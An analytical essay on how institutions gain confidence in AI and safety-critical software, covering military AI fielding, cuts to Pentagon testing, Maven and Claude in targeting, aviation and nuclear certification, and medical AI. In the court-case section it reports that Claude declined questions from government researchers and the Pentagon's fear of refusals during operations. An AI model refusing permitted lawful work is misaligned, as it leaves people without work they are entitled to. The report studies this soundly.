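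An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force, but the order apparently doesn't require one for an approval. This may help correct the usual imbalance, in which officials get blamed for accidents but seldom for delays. But a busy official might also approve a doubtful system to avoid the paperwork.

### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has had the strongest reasons to learn about systems by using them. It had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so it turned to cheap drones. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that these drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. On some of them, a human picks the target and software steers the final approach, so the drone can keep going when jamming cuts its radio link.

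An army can field target-tracking software for drones early at fairly low risk, because a jammed drone without it is probably lost anyway. If the software loses track of a tank, the army usually loses one cheap drone, and the camera often shows what went wrong. Suppose a brigade flies 300 drones in a week under real jamming, half with the old software and half with the new. With the old software, 45 drones hit their targets, and with the new software, 68 do. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100, so the week's flights would be a decent trial of the new software.

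The 70% figure covers all drones, including the many that people steer all the way, so it doesn't measure how well AI guidance works. Little seems to be public about how Ukraine tests the guidance software before issuing it. The reasoning also depends on a human choosing the target. Footage of a direct hit on a truck may not show who was in it, so a drone that chose its own targets could make mistakes that its users never discovered.

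### The cut to the test office

The United States has moved towards faster fielding while reducing independent checks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office, which oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons and reports on them to him and to Congress. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, ended its contractor support and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

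Sources differ on how large the office was before the cut. Figures in a table in the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The lawmakers' letter gives an initial figure of 126, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilian staff. The cut was deep by any of these counts, though the office had regained some posts by January.

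The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. By GAO's figures, it had about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six just after it and about four in January. These ratios understate the change because the office also lost its contractors. For roughly two months, its staff could not access the central store of test data that those contractors managed.

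GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise in some of the weapons they oversaw. It warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The armed services still run their own tests, so fewer outside checks don't necessarily make a weapon worse. But soldiers can work around a known weakness, such as poor performance in snow, much more easily than an undocumented one.

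In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, and GAO was concerned that the services might be using the fast-track route to avoid operational tests. The Pentagon has also shared less about what the tests find. The lawmakers' letter says that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

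### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon, which now uses Department of War as a secondary name, adopted an AI strategy on January 9 that comes close to the third option, fielding systems widely and learning from use (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries so that it could deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

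The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In principle, it could waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't easily find out which tests it has waived.

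Hegseth argues that the old process was also dangerous. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Some critics accept part of this argument. In War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of such barriers long overdue and report that getting a single system cleared for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times.

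But his comparison of risks can't be right for every use. A clerk can correct a poor maintenance schedule drafted by a model, but if the model puts the wrong building on a target list, people may die before anyone notices. The strategy applies the same 30-day target to both uses and gives no estimate of either risk.

A month is long enough to put thousands of stored questions to a language model, if somebody has already written the questions and agreed on the answers, but it allows few trials with people. A staff that ran one planning exercise a day with the new model could complete 30, and even if all went well, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%. The Pentagon only began asking companies for software to automate such evaluations in March, two months after setting the 30-day target.

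The strategy relies on feedback from the field to find what testing misses. It calls for giving AI to operators, collecting their reactions within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The department will then choose which projects to fund based mainly on how much they are used and how they affect the mission. Use is easier to measure, but it rises when operators accept everything the software recommends, including its mistakes.

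An army can also save time without skipping tests. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. The lawmakers say the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

The Pentagon has been more careful with code written by AI. Rules that took effect on September 8, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, treat this code as unverified. A human has to review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that matters for security or safety.

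### The June memorandum and after

In his national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump tried to combine speed with proof. The White House ordered standard testing methods and told agencies to ensure that their AI systems are reliable and robust. It defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is very hard to meet because nobody can list every condition a system might face.

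The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main purpose is to keep vendors from interfering with operations. The clause could also help testers, because a model that nobody can secretly alter is more likely to behave as it did in its trials. The 30-day target makes testers' work harder, because some earlier results become obsolete with each new model.

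Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither funds assurance work nor says which office should do it. The memorandum does tell the defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the head of national intelligence to write test methods, but these are of little use without people to apply them. The requirement that agencies deploy new models within a month, which Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

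The policy was still changing in December. The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 does not seem to have appeared. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the office preparing it is to develop a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo had set deadlines for that work.

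A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would understand how its units fight and could work quickly. But they would also be judging equipment their own commanders wanted, a conflict of interest that an independent test office is supposed to avoid.

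### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI heavily against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data that put the campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Project Maven says it has since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

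A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had checked them around the clock, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target, or less than three at 5,000 targets a day. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

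Central Command relied on AI on a large scale, by the definition used here, because it used software to rank targets. But the totals above don't measure how many decisions AI made. Analysts may have known about many of the 1,000 targets for years and used the software mainly to rank them. The totals also don't show how many of the software's recommendations officers rejected, or how many of the 13,000 strikes began with a recommendation.

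It did so with little public evidence that the software was accurate. The latest published figure for Maven's object recognition was two years old and worse than the figure for human analysts. Secret tests may have had better results. Even so, the campaign is strong evidence against the claim that commanders won't rely on a system until somebody has proved what it can do. They were fighting a war, and the software saved them time.

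A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. No published investigation seems to have established whether AI played any part in the strike, so it isn't yet evidence that the software failed, or that the software worked properly and people made the mistake.

The Pentagon could have used the campaign to measure the software's accuracy. If an independent team had checked 300 randomly chosen recommendations and found 5% wrong, the Pentagon would know the true error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a check. Without one, the Pentagon can't work out the error rate, even with the experience of 13,000 strikes.

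### Who may limit the use of Claude

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic when the war began. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the January strategy had called for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho quote its reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic didn't believe current models were reliable enough for such weapons, and said using them that way would endanger American troops and civilians. It considered the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

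On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of its contractors' work as well as its own.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a vendor able to forbid a lawful use has a say in military operations that nobody voted to give it. Unlike a software company, elected leaders, the courts and the chain of command answer to the public for how the armed forces fight. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result.

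Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and so would make Claude useless to much of the defence industry (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His account goes well beyond the two exceptions that Anthropic says it asked for, and is hard to reconcile with Central Command's use of Claude to rank targets.

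Anthropic's strongest argument is that a developer may know the limits of its model better than the buyer does. When nobody has shown that a model can safely operate a weapon by itself, a contract that forbids this use serves the same purpose as a limit on operating conditions. Kane and Chaudhry are uneasy about leaving such decisions to private companies, but they argue that the Pentagon has weakened its claim to make them alone by failing to build the capacity to check what vendors deliver.

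In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on a case in which Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. It held that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable and that the law didn't require Anthropic to have intended harm.

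That finding is narrower than a finding that Claude is unreliable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

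The case was still open in late November. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials had asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the Pentagon reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one.

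Both sides based their arguments on unreliability, but they feared different failures. The Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse a lawful order, while Anthropic worried that a model in charge of a weapon would attack the wrong people. Testers could investigate both. For example, if they gave a fixed version of the model 3,000 independent and realistic military tasks and it refused none, the upper 95% confidence limit on its refusal rate would be about 0.1%. Testing could not settle whether a company should be allowed to write limits into a contract, because that is a question about authority.

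### Whether operators bypass systems they distrust

Kane and Chaudhry see a different danger in the 30-day target. They argue that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has determined how it fails, and that soldiers in the field bypass systems they don't trust. If so, rushing a model into service would defeat its own purpose, and better testing would increase its use.

Users who discover a system's faults for themselves may plausibly stop relying on it even for tasks it does well. An officer who catches a model reporting a bridge that doesn't exist may go back to her paper map. If testers had told her that the model makes this kind of error but gives accurate distances, she could have kept using it for distances. Fighter pilots similarly learned to ignore older ground-collision warnings, though because of the false alarms they had experienced rather than a missing test report.

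But the article doesn't describe a case in which troops bypassed an AI system because it was untested, and there is very little public field evidence that they do. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. Operators could do both, perhaps deferring at first and rejecting the system after some bad mistakes. Without data on which is more common, the argument is hard to test, because both too much reliance and too little would fit it.

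The clearest refusal to use a system in 2026 came from Trump, who ordered agencies to stop using Claude the day before American ships were firing missiles in the Iran campaign. Central Command used it anyway in the opening 24 hours. By November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The leadership had rejected Claude because of the dispute over control, not because operators had found mistakes in its work. Its continued use during the war suggests that an organisation may keep relying on software it has publicly rejected, at least until it has a replacement.

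Doubts about reliability may limit what people let AI do more than how often they use it. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding what to hit, but that humans must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A commander with that view could use AI to rank a thousand targets a day and still refuse to let it fire.

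Bypassing would also be easy to miss. If an officer opened Maven every morning because her orders required it, but chose targets from her own notes, a count of users would still include her. To find out whether she relied on the software, someone would have to compare its recommendations with the targets she sent forward and ask her why they differed.

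## Aviation and nuclear power: proof before use

A regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has to approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly passengers in it. Passengers rely on that approval without reading the evidence for it, much as the artillery officer may assume that somebody checked her software. The evidence is far stronger than any public evidence about military AI, but it still falls short of proof for the aircraft's software.

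### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators rank failures by the harm they could do and tolerate the worst ones least often:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest tolerated rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Most or all of the people aboard die | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few people die or suffer serious injury | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | The crew has much more work, and some people may be hurt | 1 in 100,000 | C |
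| Minor | The crew has slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted such faults to cause no more accidents than that in new designs, which meant at most one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one failure per billion hours.

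The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If one critical system on each aircraft just meets the target, the fleet still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### A requirement behind every line

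Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break, because bolts wear out in ways they have measured. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear, and those mistakes stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. Regulators therefore apply the billion-hour figure to equipment failures and leave software faults out of the calculation.

Aviation regulators accept a software standard called DO-178C, which requires more work for programs whose failure could do more harm. At level A, the strictest level, developers have to trace each requirement for the aircraft through more detailed requirements to particular lines of code, and then to tests. They have to remove or justify any line that has no requirement behind it.

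They also have to show that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. Suppose a program releases the thrust reversers only if 20 conditions all hold. Trying every combination would take more than a million tests. The level A rule requires only tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. For this program, 21 tests are enough, one with all the conditions true and 20 that each make a different condition false.

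None of this yields a failure rate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the committee behind an earlier version of the standard looked for a numerical limit on software errors but left one out because no available method gave results it could trust enough.

### Why testing can't reach the target

By the zero-failure formula, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log that many hours, and a thousand aircraft flying nine hours a day would need about 900 years.

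Littlewood and Strigini got a similar answer from a different question. They imagined somebody with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for t hours without failing, and asked how likely it is to run for another s hours. Under their assumptions, the chance is

t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion. Anyone who is highly confident in a program after a short test must have been highly confident in it before the test.

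Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

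Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th failure and its 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

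Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program gets only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A flight-control computer takes in data ten times a second or more, so it can't benefit. The launcher software comes closer to meeting these conditions, but its testers are short of independent, realistic pictures rather than computing time.

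In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence laboratory Dstl, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are unlikely to require a number that many projects can't supply, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

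### What regulators accept instead

With no failure rate to go on, regulators rely on careful development. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was weak evidence that a system met such a demanding target. If a development method has produced 20 systems and all 20 met their goals, someone who started with no opinion of the method should still expect about a 4.5% chance that the next system will miss its goal. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority knew about this gap in the evidence when it certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, a paper on how to build systems that people can check, quotes the authority's Brian Perry conceding that the authority could not establish the software "to a fully verifiable level".

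When the first passengers boarded an A320, they and the regulator were relying on software whose failure rate nobody knew. The best evidence that such software is safe came after approval. Airliners with digital controls have since flown for hundreds of millions of hours, and software has caused very few of their accidents. Civil aviation therefore shows how much evidence short of proof a cautious institution demands, but it is a poor example of people refusing to rely on a system without proof.

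### Neural networks and the rules

A trained neural network has no lines of code that can each be traced to a requirement. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that a computer adjusted until the outputs matched the examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains how this affects the usual certification method. Nobody wrote a requirement for each number, and nobody can identify the ones that make the network recognise a runway. Measuring how much of the code the tests reached also becomes useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single picture can produce a score of 100%.

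In 2017, Sikorsky kept machine learning out of a helicopter meant to fly itself because the technology's reliability could not be proven. The company was aiming for one failure in a billion flight hours. "Machine learning cannot be verified and certified," its director of autonomy programmes told Breaking Defense in *Artificial Stupidity*.

Regulators have since created a limited path to approval for machine learning. The FAA starts with individual products. The first case it agreed on was a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests cruising altitudes that save fuel or are otherwise better, using a small neural network in place of a slow calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the tool is classed as level D. Collins described the tool's intended operating conditions, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy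 the existing rules.

EASA prefers to write general guidance first. For now it will accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before delivery and then stay fixed, and only below levels A and B. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives their publication date as November 10, 2025, and Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal would apply them to each branch of aviation. In the summer of 2026, EASA (2026) asked for comments on guidance for more advanced automation, in which the human may be elsewhere or not involved at all. Guidance on what an applicant should show is still a long way from approval of such a system.

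The two regulators may eventually share a standard, which the engineering society SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing. The first version will cover only fixed networks at level C or below, according to their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed a draft, due on December 31.

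According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's more basic objection is that the draft has too much about how developers should work and too little about how to evaluate the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error, the effect of small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the inputs the network should handle. This seems right for a neural network, because an orderly development process reveals little about what the network has learned.

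The time needed to measure failure rates is a good reason to stop at level C. Testers could show level C's rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours by running 100 copies without a failure for about four months. To show level B's rate, they would have to run the same 100 copies without a failure for about 34 years.

### Überlingen

Approving a machine leaves open the question of who should obey it. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects other aircraft through their transponders. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

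On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller at his screens in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded a climb. They kept descending, and the controller, who could not see the TCAS command, repeated his instruction. The 757's crew also descended, following a command from their own TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

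The Russian crew had reasons to put the controller first, so their choice is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and some of the crew's documents described it as a backup to air traffic control. The same conflict between a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. After Überlingen, the international rules changed to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them the opposite.

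TCAS gave the right advice, but following it keeps a crew safe only if the other crew follows it too, so more testing would not have saved anyone. Military units that share airspace or a stretch of front have the same problem. If one battery holds fire whenever its software labels an aircraft as friendly, and the next battery waits for headquarters, a pilot can't know which rule applies.

### The 737 MAX

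The Boeing 737 MAX failed even though pilots and airlines had official assurance that they could rely on it. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions, based on a reading from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in ordinary flight as a major failure, two ranks below catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not know. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

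In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software had done what its specification required, so it would have passed verification. The mistake was in the specification and in the severity rating of the failure, which had determined how much checking MCAS would get.

Trust in the regulator then fell along with trust in the aircraft. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within about a day and Europe soon followed, while the FAA was still defending it. The FAA grounded it on March 13. EASA had normally accepted much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, but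 it insisted on its own review before the MAX could return to service.

The effects lasted for years. The FAA took back from Boeing the job of signing off each new MAX, and returned part of it only in September 2025. The FAA (2026) approved a smaller model, the MAX-7, on August 3 after reviewing it for almost a decade, and stressed that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. Passengers came back sooner, and airlines now fly the MAX worldwide. Most of the lost trust was therefore among the people who read the evidence, and an army would probably lose trust among the same kind of people. If officials approve one bad targeting system, the people who review the next one may no longer believe test reports.

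### Nuclear backups

Nuclear engineers face the same unknown failure rate, and they deal with it by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance did not let anyone assume in a safety case that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down. Testers can demonstrate that rate by running about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

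If the plant has to be safer than that, the extra safety must come from something other than software. The British reactor Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, has a computerised protection system and a second one, built from magnetic components, that runs no software. Suppose each of two such systems fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But if one in ten of the first system's failures also disables the second, both fail once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

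Writing a program twice is a poor way to get versions that fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from one specification. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Across a million test inputs, the average version failed on about 7 in 10,000, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that inputs that are hard for one programmer are also hard for others.

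It is also very hard to discover how much two systems' failures overlap. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Someone who concluded from this that the failures were independent would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Designers look for backups that work in different ways, with separate sensors and power supplies. They also keep the protective function simple. A shutdown system only compares a few measurements with fixed limits and drops the control rods if one is out of range. Because it is separate from the complicated control software, engineers can check it thoroughly, and a fault in that software can't easily spread to it. Even so, a single event can defeat several backups. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors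 shut down as designed when the earthquake hit, but the tsunami that followed knocked out backup power for several of them.

### Borrowing these methods for war

An army could adopt the ranking of failures almost unchanged. The launcher software would then need far more evidence to direct the guns than to send a second drone to look. The 737 MAX case suggests that somebody other than the vendor should do the ranking, and should redo it whenever the system gains new powers. An army could also use the aviation rules for the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the program that turns a position in the picture into map coordinates.

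The nuclear ceiling looks even more useful. An army could decide that no safety case may assume learned recognition software gets fewer than 1 in 100 labels wrong, whatever its test score. A commander who needs an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have to get the remaining tenfold reduction from a radar, an observer or a second look. The ceiling would also ease some of the pressure on testers, since nobody would gain by claiming reliability above it.

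Simple protective functions can also be transferred to military AI as runtime monitors. A separate lock could prevent a drone from releasing a weapon within 500 metres of any hospital on a list, though its reliability would depend on the accuracy of the list and of the drone's position estimate.

People may also accept weaker software if they can examine it. The American intelligence research agency IARPA once ran a contest for analysis software that barred programs unable to explain their reasoning in plain English. Its director told Breaking Defense that the rule reduced performance by 20–30%, but that analysts used the resulting tools. He was describing his own programme, and nobody seems to have checked whether analysts would have refused better tools that gave no explanation.

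An enemy weakens most of these methods, perhaps backups most of all. Netting that blocks both visible light and heat can make a camera and a heat sensor fail together every time. Using different sensors is still worthwhile because it makes the enemy's job harder and more expensive, but the army can't reliably calculate the chance of both failing by multiplying their separate failure rates.

An enemy can also trigger a safety function on purpose. When a reactor shuts down needlessly, its owner loses some electricity. But if drones fly home whenever their satellite position looks wrong, an enemy with a jammer can send them all home, and an air-defence battery that stops firing when in doubt is exposed to the next missile. Airlines have had a milder form of this problem near war zones, where false satellite signals have set off warnings to pull up in aircraft at cruising height. The first version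 of the SAE and EUROCAE standard won't help with deliberate interference because it excludes information security.

Much of the confidence in aircraft also comes from changing designs slowly, so that years of service remain good evidence about the next model. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection from faults calls for simple, conservative designs. If an army left its recognition software unchanged for five years, the enemy would have that long to study it. The army could, however, keep the lock that stops drones from approaching hospitals unchanged and update the recognition software whenever the enemy changes its camouflage netting.

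## Medicine and driverless cars: evidence gathered in use

Hospitals use AI programs, and passengers ride in driverless cars, on much less evidence than regulators demand for an airliner's flight controls. Developers test these products before release, but everyone involved expects to find some faults in use. An army will also learn much of what it knows about its launcher software after issuing it, so it matters how well medicine and the car industry learn from use.

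### Approving medical software that will change

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. For most AI devices, the manufacturer has to show only that the product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. It can often do this by running the program on stored scans and comparing the output with the opinion of a panel of specialists. It seldom has to track whether patients did better.

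One reason for this tolerance is that most of these programs advise a doctor, who can overrule them. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Such reporting works fairly well for a pump that stops, but less well for a program that reads X-rays. If the program misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, the patient may be diagnosed with cancer a year later without anyone thinking to check the program's original result.

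Retraining a program casts doubt on its old test results, which makes updates a problem for the FDA as well as the Pentagon. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, explained in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The current version of that guidance dates from August 18, 2025, according to The National Law Review. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, its methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

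A company selling a program that finds collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would promise to test each new version on 2,000 images kept out of training, and to release that version only if it missed no more collapsed lungs than the old one. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application. The company generally has to take a significant change outside the plan back to the agency.

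The Pentagon could ask its vendors for a similar plan. Its 30-day target for new models leaves little time to decide which tests a new version must pass, and a plan would settle that before the version existed. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and an enemy does not announce new netting the way a scanner company usually announces new scanners.

### Radiologists with a better reader beside them

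Letting doctors overrule the software protects patients only if the doctors are good at deciding when to do so. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals.

The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI program's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each patient they stated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Some radiologists read the same X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings, so the researchers could see how the AI changed the same doctor's view of the same patient.

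The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the program never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

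Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Leaving out a constant term, the model is

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the program's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who combined the opinions correctly would have b = 1 for the program's prediction and d = 1 for their own reading. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the program's prediction about a quarter of the correct weight.

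Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid in the lungs, and the program's prediction should multiply the odds by 8. Her estimate should rise to 67%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%.

This mistake alone can't explain the result, because somebody who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the program's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have the condition, a shadow makes the radiologist 60% sure of it, and the program's estimate is 40%. Since 40% is well above 15%, she takes it as further evidence of the condition and, with the estimated weights, becomes 67% sure. But if the program's lower estimate was based on the same shadow, she should have become less sure.

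The researchers found that when the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining the program's estimate with their own would have lowered them.

The gains and losses from the two mistakes almost exactly cancel out. In about a quarter of the readings, the model predicted that AI would help, and the average error fell by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rest, it rose by 0.03 to 0.04. The program helped most when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist, reading without it, was already highly confident that the condition was absent.

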